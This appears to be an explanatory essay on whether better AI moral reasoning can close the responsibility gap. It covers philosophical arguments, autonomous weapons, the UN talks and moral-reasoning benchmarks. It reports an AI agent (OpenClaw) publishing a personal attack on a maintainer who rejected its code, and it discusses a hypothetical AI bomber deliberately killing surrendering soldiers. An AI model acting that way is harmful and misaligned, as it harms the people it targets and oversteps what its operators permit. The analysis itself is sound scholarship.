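# Whether better AI reasoning about ethics can close the accountability gap

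## What accountability is, and how AI can leave a gap in it

Accountability is a relation between someone who acts and someone else who can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Ministers are accountable to parliaments in this way, and surgeons to medical boards. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now steer cars, write software and help decide who gets a loan, often with little supervision, and the people who build and use them cannot always foresee what they will do. When such a system causes harm, there may be an accountability gap, where someone should answer for the harm but no one can appropriately do so. Philosophers usually call this a "responsibility gap".

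Some people expect the accountability gap to shrink as AI gets better at reasoning about ethics. On this capability view, a system that can grasp moral reasons, weigh them and act on them well enough could answer for its own conduct. The opposing view, the personhood argument, holds that accountability depends on being a person, someone whom others can punish, who owes others answers and who has legal standing. On that view, better ethical reasoning provides none of these things. A fairly strict definition of "accountability" helps in judging between the two views, because people confuse it with several related ideas.

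### Accountability and its neighbours

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a way to tell whether a European Union agency was accountable, and defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor can be an official or an organisation, so the definition does not by itself restrict accountability to human beings.

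Publishing information falls short of this because nobody in particular has to examine it. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens thinks sanctions must also be possible, even if nobody uses them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. His definition still uses the milder word "consequences", partly because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can count as a consequence.

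Suppose a school caretaker mops the entrance hall and puts out no warning sign. A parent slips and breaks a wrist. The caretaker caused the harm, whether or not they did anything wrong. Moral blame is appropriate if the caretaker knew the floor was slippery and couldn't be bothered to fetch the sign, but not if a child ran off with the sign a minute earlier.

The parent may ask why there was no sign. The caretaker is answerable if it is appropriate to ask this and the caretaker can give reasons, even poor ones. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can fall on someone blameless. For example, the school may owe the parent money even though the head teacher was at home at the time. Accountability applies when the school's governors call the caretaker to a meeting, ask questions, decide whether the answers are good enough, and have the power to issue a warning or end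 the contract.

In practice, these can occur separately. An insurer can pay the parent without anyone explaining anything, and the caretaker can give the parent a full and honest explanation without facing a body with the power to act on it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" for the first of three steps, giving reasons, which is followed by debate and consequences. A chatbot will produce reasons for almost anything on request, but even if those reasons are the true ones, giving them completes only the first step.

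### How a learning machine opens the gap

Suppose a cleaning robot that learns its own rounds replaces the caretaker. After some weeks it starts mopping the hall at ten past eight, when the hall is usually empty, but one day the parents come early. Most later writers start from the argument in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which runs roughly as follows.

It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on them. This causes no trouble with ordinary machines, because the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that.

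Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour in an office tower, so that the executive misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift has changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure, or ruled out failures altogether, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The user had even less influence over it. Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can find every mistake, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Nobody can fully test a network that keeps changing as it learns in use. And an agent that acts far from its maker may do harm long before the maker hears of it.

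So society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it would be unjust to blame any human. The argument is weakest where it infers that someone who could not predict a failure is not responsible for it. A manufacturer may know that a few lifts in a hundred will misbehave and still choose to sell them. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That reply seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, and for similar reasons some writers deny that there is a gap at all.

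The argument is also incomplete. It rules out holding the maker or the user responsible, but there is a gap only if the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias doesn't argue for this. A footnote says that the gap "concerns the human part" of the relationship between human and machine, and Matthias's doctoral thesis, published as *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("automata as bearers of rights", 2008), has a subtitle that calls for a change in the law. Later writers supplied the missing step. In Oimann and Tollon's restatement in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), the machine may have caused the harm but is not enough of an agent to be responsible for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the point in legal terms, saying that because an AI agent lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity, it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. This is the step that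 better moral reasoning might overturn. If an AI system could itself answer for what it did, there would be no gap, however little its makers had foreseen.

Cases where the culprit can't be found and plain accidents can both look like accountability gaps. Someone who treads in chewing gum may never find the person who dropped it, but that person is still responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that AI must create a gap, uses this example to distinguish a missing culprit from one who does not exist. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the amount we strongly intuit someone should bear. When lightning strikes a barn, we have no intuition that anyone should bear responsibility, so there is no gap. Anyone who claims there is a gap in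 the cleaning robot case therefore needs a reason to treat the broken wrist as more than bad luck.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was concerned with blame, which is only part of what can be lacking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call his problem the culpability gap. Their example is a crash involving an automated driving system. A driver, a carmaker, two software firms, a standards agency and all the other drivers whose data shaped the system each contributed to it. Perhaps someone could have avoided the crash, but each of them has a decent excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that big bureaucracies produced such situations long before machines could learn.

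A moral accountability gap arises when, for example, a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the grounds for it. Even if nobody has done anything wrong, the ordinary practice of giving one another reasons suffers. The public accountability gap concerns officials, and here Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt Bovens's definition. When a government automates its decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which contractors who ran welfare systems for American states could not or would not disclose why those systems had failed.

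The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm before it happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that the product benefits the public and that limiting its damage is somebody else's job.

Better moral reasoning in the AI would affect these gaps differently. If a diagnostic system could state its real grounds, the doctor could pass them on to the patient. But better reasoning would do little about a contractor that prefers not to disclose its files, or a manager who has never thought about the question. It would also leave the humans' excuses as good as before, so the culpability gap closes only if the AI itself can fittingly be blamed.

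### The personhood argument

The case against that can be set out in three premises.

1. An actor is accountable only if it is a fit target of demands for explanation and of sanctions, meaning consequences such as a fine, prison or the loss of a licence that others impose because of what it did.
2. Only something with certain properties of persons is a fit target of those demands and sanctions.
3. Better moral reasoning gives an AI system none of these properties.

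It follows that better moral reasoning does not make an AI system accountable, and that the gap stays open where no human can fittingly answer for a harm. An AI that reasons better about ethics may well do less harm, in which case fewer gaps arise, but the argument is about the harms that still happen.

Premise 1 is close to Bovens's definition. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defends the premise for AI and holds that there is no accountability without sanctions. Kun's model is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that bound the king of England. Twenty-five barons formed the forum, any four of them could bring a complaint to the king, and the sanction was armed force. Kun argues that today's AI is too often unaccountable because the people it affects cannot question it, argue with it or sanction it. In one of Kun's examples, the Houston school district used a company's secret algorithm to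 rate its teachers and based dismissals and pay rises on the ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced.

In Kun's remedy, though, the forum mostly questions a "responsible party", such as the developer, and not the AI. Kun also thinks that sanctions exist to steer future conduct, and the last stage of Kun's model is updating the AI. This seems to conflict with the personhood argument. If a sanction is whatever makes the actor behave better next time, then retraining looks like a sanction, and a machine can be retrained. A defender of premise 2 would say that retraining is repair, like adjusting a lift, and not punishment.

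It is less clear which properties premise 2 refers to, since its defenders name different ones. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* settles on the capacity to be affected, arguing that praise, anger and punishment are pointless if they cannot affect their target physically or mentally. The chapter treats this capacity as necessary but not sufficient, since a dog feels pain but we don't hold it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* points to a kind of autonomy that a product of engineering cannot have. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points to the ability to make commitments and own them. Lawyers tend to mean legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued.

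Premise 3 is much easier to defend on some readings of the property than on others. If the property is feeling, premise 3 looks secure, since a superb moral reasoner might feel nothing. If it is legal personality, premise 3 is also true, because legislatures confer that status and could confer it on a system that reasons badly. If it is the ability to act for reasons, better moral reasoning looks like progress towards it, so premise 3 needs an argument.

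*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral competence, which is picking out what matters morally and judging well, from moral agency, which is acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for what one does. A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) could gain a great deal of moral competence without any moral agency. Keshet goes further, arguing that a model neither owns its outputs as commitments nor lets reasons guide them, because they come from a probabilistic mapping learned from data. Moral reasoning in the output doesn't change this, however good it gets, which is what premise 3 needs. But the argument assumes that a complete description in terms of probabilities leaves no room for reasons. A complete description of a brain in terms of neurons doesn't obviously leave room for them either, and most of us still think that people act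 for reasons. Keshet considers and rejects objections from functionalism, the view that what a mind does matters and what it is made of does not, but functionalists are unlikely to be persuaded.

### What the capability view denies

A supporter of the capability view can reject premise 2 or premise 3. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the best guide to rejecting premise 2. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what companies, courts and states do without treating them as agents. An agent in this basic sense needs only some representation of how things are, some goals, and the capacity to act on both. A moral agent, whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others can blame for them, has to meet a higher standard. List tentatively holds that companies can meet it under certain conditions and that AI systems might too. On this view, regulators should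 allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or if liability can be transferred to someone else under an existing arrangement. List treats consciousness separately, as a possible ground for giving AI a stronger moral status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also resists premise 2 and calls for ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable.

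The second route is to accept that persons have something special and identify it as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. If that is right, premise 3 is false, or will be once AI is good enough. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a group with this kind of view, who think rationality, interactivity and normative judgement are enough for moral agency if the system's organisation is complex enough. The paper itself sides with the sceptics and holds that accountability "cannot migrate to machines".

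Oimann and Tollon argue that the two sides fail to resolve their dispute because they disagree about what makes an agent responsible. One side thinks that an agent's capacities settle whether it is responsible, and that our resentment or gratitude at best reflects that fact. The other, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, thinks that our practices of holding one another responsible are what make someone responsible. The first side would therefore check premise 2 by examining the machine, while the second treats it as a description of a practice, which can change. These theorists add that the response must be fitting, because toddlers would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Oimann and Tollon found no author who takes Strawson's side and also believes in the gap. If their explanation is right, part of the dispute about AI is a much older dispute about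 responsibility, and no discovery about AI will settle that part.

### *No One to Blame*

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) give an unusually systematic version of the personhood argument. They look for conditions under which accountability is impossible whatever anyone does, whereas most research treats accountability gaps as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove.

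They searched one database, screened the 472 results, followed up citations and kept 15 papers. They added 27 interviews from an earlier project, with 13 technical specialists, seven lawyers and seven people who study AI's social side. They drew nine categories and 20 narrower themes from this material, then turned the themes into 20 questions. They applied these questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

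The two categories that matter most here are sanction incapacity and moral incapacity. Sanction incapacity means that nobody can meaningfully sanction the actor at the centre of the complaint. The actor may lack legal personhood, so that no one can sue or fine it, or it may be a product that cannot bear blame. Some interviewees asserted this without giving a basis, like the engineering manager who said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Moral incapacity is meant to be more fundamental. According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI systems have no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and better engineering will not change this. They hold that sanction incapacity follows logically from moral incapacity. One interviewee, a professor, compared AI to a pet: "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." If every actor that might be held accountable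 lacks the capacity, governance can only move the problem or contain it, for instance by making humans liable regardless of fault or by restricting where such systems operate.

This is useful evidence of how scholars and practitioners think, but much weaker evidence that AI can never be accountable. Counting passages in which people say that machines cannot bear blame does not show that those people are right, and the interviewers did not design their questions around this topic. The logical step is also doubtful, since companies regularly pay fines even though they have no feelings to hurt. Nguyen and colleagues even describe being accountable as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. They add that institutions confer it only on those they expect to be capable of the role, but the capability view disputes what the role requires.

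The OpenClaw case shows the difficulty. An agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It later posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a sign that it cannot "understand, experience, or learn from consequences". But a more capable agent might plausibly come to understand and learn from consequences, whether or not it could experience them. Nobody could identify the agent's operator for over a week. For that time at least, the problem was partly of the chewing-gum kind, because a human somewhere could have been asked to explain.

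### Which cases test which premise

Two cases test Premise 2 from opposite directions. A robot weapon that kills surrendering soldiers raises the question of whether something must be able to suffer to be a fit target of punishment. The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, raises the question of how a company came to count as responsible even though it cannot suffer. The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and the laws that refuse AI personhood concern legal standing, the only property on the list that a legislature can grant.

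Tests of AI moral reasoning are relevant to premise 3 because they help show what better reasoning amounts to. The case of the AI agent that attacked a real software project during a safety test is also relevant, and it provides evidence from the agent's conduct as well as its answers.

An AI trustee or executor would test premises 1 and 2 together, because these offices carry legal duties and a court needs some way to hold whoever fails in them to account. The AI-managed companies proposed in Argentina and Delaware in 2026 also test both premises, since the company would have legal standing and it is unclear who would bear a fine imposed on it. The whole dispute assumes that when an AI system does harm, there may be no human or company who can fittingly answer for it. An airline's chatbot and self-driving cars test that assumption rather than any of the three premises.

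## A robot weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

Torpedoes and cruise missiles have long steered themselves part of the way to a target. An autonomous weapon also selects the target itself, with no human involved in the decision to fire. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The laws of war allow soldiers to kill within limits, one of which protects enemies who have surrendered.

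In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. The AI attacks deliberately, without having misread the scene or its orders. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, or that it wants revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. None of these reasons justifies the bombing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the pilot is an AI.

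The AI could bomb the surrendering soldiers without feeling hatred. Sparrow explains in a footnote that the AI's "reasons" may be an observer's description of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. If engineers program a weapon to preserve friendly forces and damage enemy morale, that calculation could lead to the bombing.

Real weapons may be more likely to fail by not noticing the surrender. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) examines whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender. That is largely a problem of perception, and better moral reasoning would do little for a machine that can't recognise a white flag. In the 2007 case, the machine is stipulated to recognise the surrender and kills the soldiers anyway, so better moral reasoning seems to be exactly what it needs.

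Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. A freak accident doesn't break this rule, but using a weapon does if typically no one can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

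Sparrow later developed a separate argument that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that they are no different in this from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew that fires over a hill may know nothing about the people on the other side. That seems a fair reply to the later argument, but it is weaker against his 2007 argument, because someone can at least ask the artillery crew afterwards why they fired.

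### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on that risk by using it. A weapon that learns may also act more on its experience than on its original program. Blaming the programmers for what it does then would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This is close to Matthias's argument, but Sparrow adds that the choice is in some sense the machine's own.

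The officer who sent the weapon is the more natural candidate for responsibility, and the one armies prefer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But a stray shell doesn't choose anything, and armies want autonomous weapons because they hope the weapons will choose targets well. If the weapon really chooses, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. At some point, Sparrow argues, it becomes unfair to punish the officer for a decision the officer did not control.

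Sparrow expects that making a human approve every strike would solve the problem only for a while. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Once one country stops requiring approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval also means less than it appears to if an AI has already sorted the radar signals into friends and enemies, because the pilot who approves the strike relies on that sorting.

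That leaves the machine. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the worry about punishing it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

### Why punishment might require suffering

Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. We must therefore at least be able to imagine punishing them. A murderer who escapes to a desert island is still guilty, because we know what punishing a murderer would involve. It is much harder to say what punishing a robot bomber would involve.

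Sparrow considers several ways to punish the machine. If it earned wages, a court could dock them. Guards could lock it up, or engineers could restrict it through its programming, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. These might satisfy our wish for revenge, but Sparrow doubts that any of them would be punishment, because punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that we take seriously. A victim's widow who asks whether the machine has been punished for its crime will not be content to hear that its gears need oil, or that it can no longer play chess online. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it something if it turned out to be innocent because another aircraft had dropped the bomb.

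A machine that met this standard would be what Sparrow calls a full "moral person". We could put it on trial, but we would also have to mourn its death in battle as we mourn a soldier's. That would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives. A machine that fell short of the standard could be sent to war as a mere tool, but it couldn't be punished. Sparrow doesn't claim to have proved that no machine could ever suffer, but clearly leans toward that view.

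The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Sparrow mentions that armies also expect uncrewed aircraft to be cheaper, and that machines may react faster than people. An army might want robot soldiers for those reasons even if it had to mourn them. More importantly, the dilemma works only if the same feature makes something punishable and gives it a claim on our concern, and List, for example, treats these as separate questions.

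The claim about suffering also depends on what punishment is for, which Sparrow discusses in a footnote. On the retributive theory, wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, and it is natural to think they deserve to suffer. Sparrow says deterrence also suggests a need for suffering, but concedes that rehabilitation may not require any.

The point about deterrence is doubtful. A penalty deters if the prospect of it changes behaviour, and Sparrow allows that an intelligent robot may have internal states that work like desires. A robot whose plans gave weight to keeping its wages could avoid bombing prisoners for that reason, whether or not losing the wages would hurt. A practical difficulty, unrelated to feeling, is that destroying one aircraft does little to deter a thousand others running the same software unless that software takes the loss into account.

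So the case supports premise 2 of the personhood argument (about what makes a fit target for sanctions) mainly for people who think sanctions must be retributive. The consequences in Bovens's definition do not have to be painful.

### Whether a machine that feels nothing can understand

Someone could accept all this and still think that an unfeeling machine lacks the moral understanding that blame requires. Véliz (2021) argues for this view in *Moral Zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie behaves like a moral agent but feels nothing. Véliz argues that one must know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. For an algorithm, a value can only be a weighted item on a list. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz concludes that algorithms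 are neither autonomous nor accountable.

Véliz's account is a more serious threat to the capability view than Sparrow's argument is. Sparrow leaves open that a machine could reason very well about surrender and still be entirely unsuitable for punishment, but on Véliz's account the machine wouldn't be reasoning morally at all, however good its answers were.

The rule against attacking soldiers who surrender is a good test of whether someone must have felt pain to understand why harming others is wrong. It is a better test than the case of a person who has never broken a bone but understands why it is wrong to break someone else's, because that person has felt other pains. A pilot can see why the surrender rule makes sense without imagining being burned. The soldiers are no longer a threat, and they stopped fighting because they expected to be safe if they did. If armies bombed people who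 surrendered, soldiers would have little reason to surrender. A machine that felt nothing could plausibly follow each of these steps and hold its fire because of them.

Véliz could reply that the machine would still only be ranking these considerations, and that acting for a moral reason means caring about it. But people sometimes do the right thing out of duty while feeling very little, and we usually accept that they acted for a reason. Véliz can answer that such people have cared about something at some point. An experiment on a machine's behaviour probably couldn't settle this, since a moral zombie by definition behaves just like a real moral agent.

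### Fewer crimes, and someone to answer for them

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robot weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait before it shoots, and it would not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

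Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks any that would violate them. It also includes an artificial form of guilt, a number that rises when the robot does more damage than expected. As the number rises, the system shuts off more of the robot's weapons. A working governor would stop the bombing in Sparrow's case, because soldiers who have surrendered are not a lawful target.

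Suppose, with invented numbers, that human pilots unlawfully kill ten people in a campaign and courts convict someone for four of the deaths. Robots on the same missions would unlawfully kill two people, and nobody would be convicted for either death. The robots would clearly be better for the people on the ground, since eight fewer would be unlawfully killed. The number of unpunished deaths would also fall, from six to two. But a human was responsible for each of the pilots' six unpunished killings. If Sparrow is right, nobody could fittingly be held responsible for the robots' two, so the number of accountability gaps would rise from zero to two.

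Most people, and certainly most soldiers about to surrender, would probably choose the robots. Sparrow also defends the demand for responsibility by arguing that wars would become much more brutal if nobody could prosecute war crimes. That argument is weaker if robots commit fewer crimes than people do. That leaves the claim that the dead are owed someone who answers for their deaths. This claim has some force, but it is odd to insist on it when doing so means more people die.

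Arkin's design also addresses accountability through a "responsibility advisor", which makes the operator accept responsibility before a mission and again before overriding the governor. This would narrow the gap in a way that neither side of the main dispute emphasises. The machine itself would not be accountable, but the more reliably it followed human-written rules, the better the officer would know what they were sending into battle, and the weaker their excuse would be afterwards.

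### Whether the commander can answer after all

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes Sparrow's reason for not holding the commander responsible. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm. Himmelreich replies that an officer who decides whether to use the weapon can make the difference between harm and no harm, even without choosing each target.

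This seems right for many cases. Suppose an officer sends a squad with a record of shooting prisoners to accept a surrender. Every soldier in the squad acts freely, but the officer is still to blame for sending them. Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be held responsible for its actions, but concedes in a footnote that this is an oversimplification and that others may share responsibility for the outcome. The commander could be one of them. But the officer is to blame for taking the risk, which may be a lesser wrong than bombing prisoners on purpose.

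Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes. But that rule requires a crime by someone under their command, and a machine arguably can't commit one. Commanders can also be guilty of their own crimes, but the treaty generally requires intent and knowledge for that. An officer who knowingly ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of a massacre might deserve serious blame and still fall outside both rules.

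Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare robot weapons with other engineered products, which are built to work within a stated tolerance. If a small flood destroys a bridge designed to withstand all but the worst flood in a century, the engineers or builders probably bear some blame. If a far bigger flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, as long as officials set a reasonable standard. Simpson and Müller argue that some failures of robot weapons could be acceptable in the same way if the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate how manufacturers design them.

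On this view, some deaths have no culprit and may not need one. The people who set the standard have to answer for them instead. This works better for malfunctions than for Sparrow's bombing, in which the machine works as designed and picks out its victims. A regulator who allowed even a small rate of such attacks would have to justify that decision.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's view is incoherent because it holds that the weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. According to the paper, the machine is responsible if its decisions are genuine, and humans are responsible if they aren't. Sparrow's best answer is the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that the commander does not fully control, but the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. So someone can have enough autonomy to weaken an adult's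 responsibility but too little to be responsible themselves.

The example also supports the other side. Most of us would blame the commander who gave the child the rifle, and blame them more because a child can't be held responsible. It supports the capability view too. Sparrow says we shouldn't punish children because they cannot understand the full moral significance of what they do. Children can suffer, but they lack this understanding. They gain it as they grow up, and a machine might conceivably gain it through better moral reasoning.

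Sparrow also leaves out the state. If a government's aircraft bombs prisoners, the government can explain what happened, compensate the families and withdraw the weapon. Compensation repairs some of the loss without making anyone suffer, and the fear of having to pay may make armies test their weapons more carefully. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster raises more directly the question of whether an organisation can properly be blamed.

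Many victims' families would not be satisfied with compensation. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, and that robots will leave this desire without an appropriate target. Rules about who pays can close a gap in liability, but not this gap in retribution. Danaher warns that people may find a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. The commander is the obvious scapegoat in Sparrow's case, and Sparrow also fears that an officer will be punished for something they could not control. Danaher adds that the gap creates an opportunity for those who want the law to be less concerned with retribution. If they are right, the families' anger is understandable, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to suffer.

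### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions about using weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

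The 2019 principle resembles the personhood argument, but it gives no reason why machines can't be accountable. It serves mainly to bar officers and governments from blaming the machine. Sparrow anticipated this kind of solution, writing that when agents fall uneasily between tools and persons, we tend to stipulate that they are one or the other. The principle treats every weapon as a tool. Sparrow's objection is that this may be unfair to the officer who then takes the blame.

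The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. The group of experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* repeated the sentence about machines and called for a responsible chain of human command. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised a later draft for spelling out what control involves. That draft included limits on the types of target, the area and length of an operation, and the number of attacks. It also allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets and required a way to switch the weapon off. An officer who works under such limits knows much more about what the weapon might do, so it is fairer to hold that officer to account.

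The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair said the report included measures on human judgement and control and on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

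The review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and that the convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block the rest. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Governments have so far agreed that humans remain accountable, but they have not agreed on any new binding rule to ensure that those humans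 have enough control to be held accountable.

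## Tests of AI moral reasoning

Premise 3 of the personhood argument implies that engineers could improve the moral reasoning of Sparrow's AI bomber without making it any more accountable. This claim is hard to assess without knowing what the improvement would consist of. Researchers have spent several years trying to measure how well AI systems reason about ethics.

### From Delphi to the newspaper ethicist

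In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave short verdicts on actions users typed in. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that they trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. According to Delphi, killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. On situations held back from training, its verdicts matched those of the paid workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no such training.

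Delphi also had embarrassing failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it labeled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful, but not spending $15 million. Visitors soon got it to produce racist and pro-genocide statements. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge its biases and its limited grasp of other cultures. Even at its best, Delphi predicted what a certain group of Americans would say and usually gave no reason, so its score is weak evidence of moral reasoning.

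Later experiments tested explanations as well as verdicts. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adapted Alan Turing's idea that a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. They used ten short scenarios, half involving moral wrongs, such as an armed robbery, and half involving breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers paired the best answer for each scenario with GPT-4's first attempt. The final sample of 286 American adults compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written half of them.

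The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, rational and trustworthy than the human ones, and agreed with them more, but saw no significant difference in compassion. Once they knew that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them picked it out more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the test of passing as human, perhaps partly because its answers seemed better. But GPT-4's answers were also longer on average, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

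In a 2025 journal paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a more demanding comparison than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults first rated an older model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. Then 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from the newer GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. The second group rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

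The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people rating an answer quickly may be poor judges of one that Appiah thought about for a long time. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) largely avoided both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing so that style would matter less. They also recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, alongside business students and members of the public. Participants found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few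 of them that this could easily be chance.

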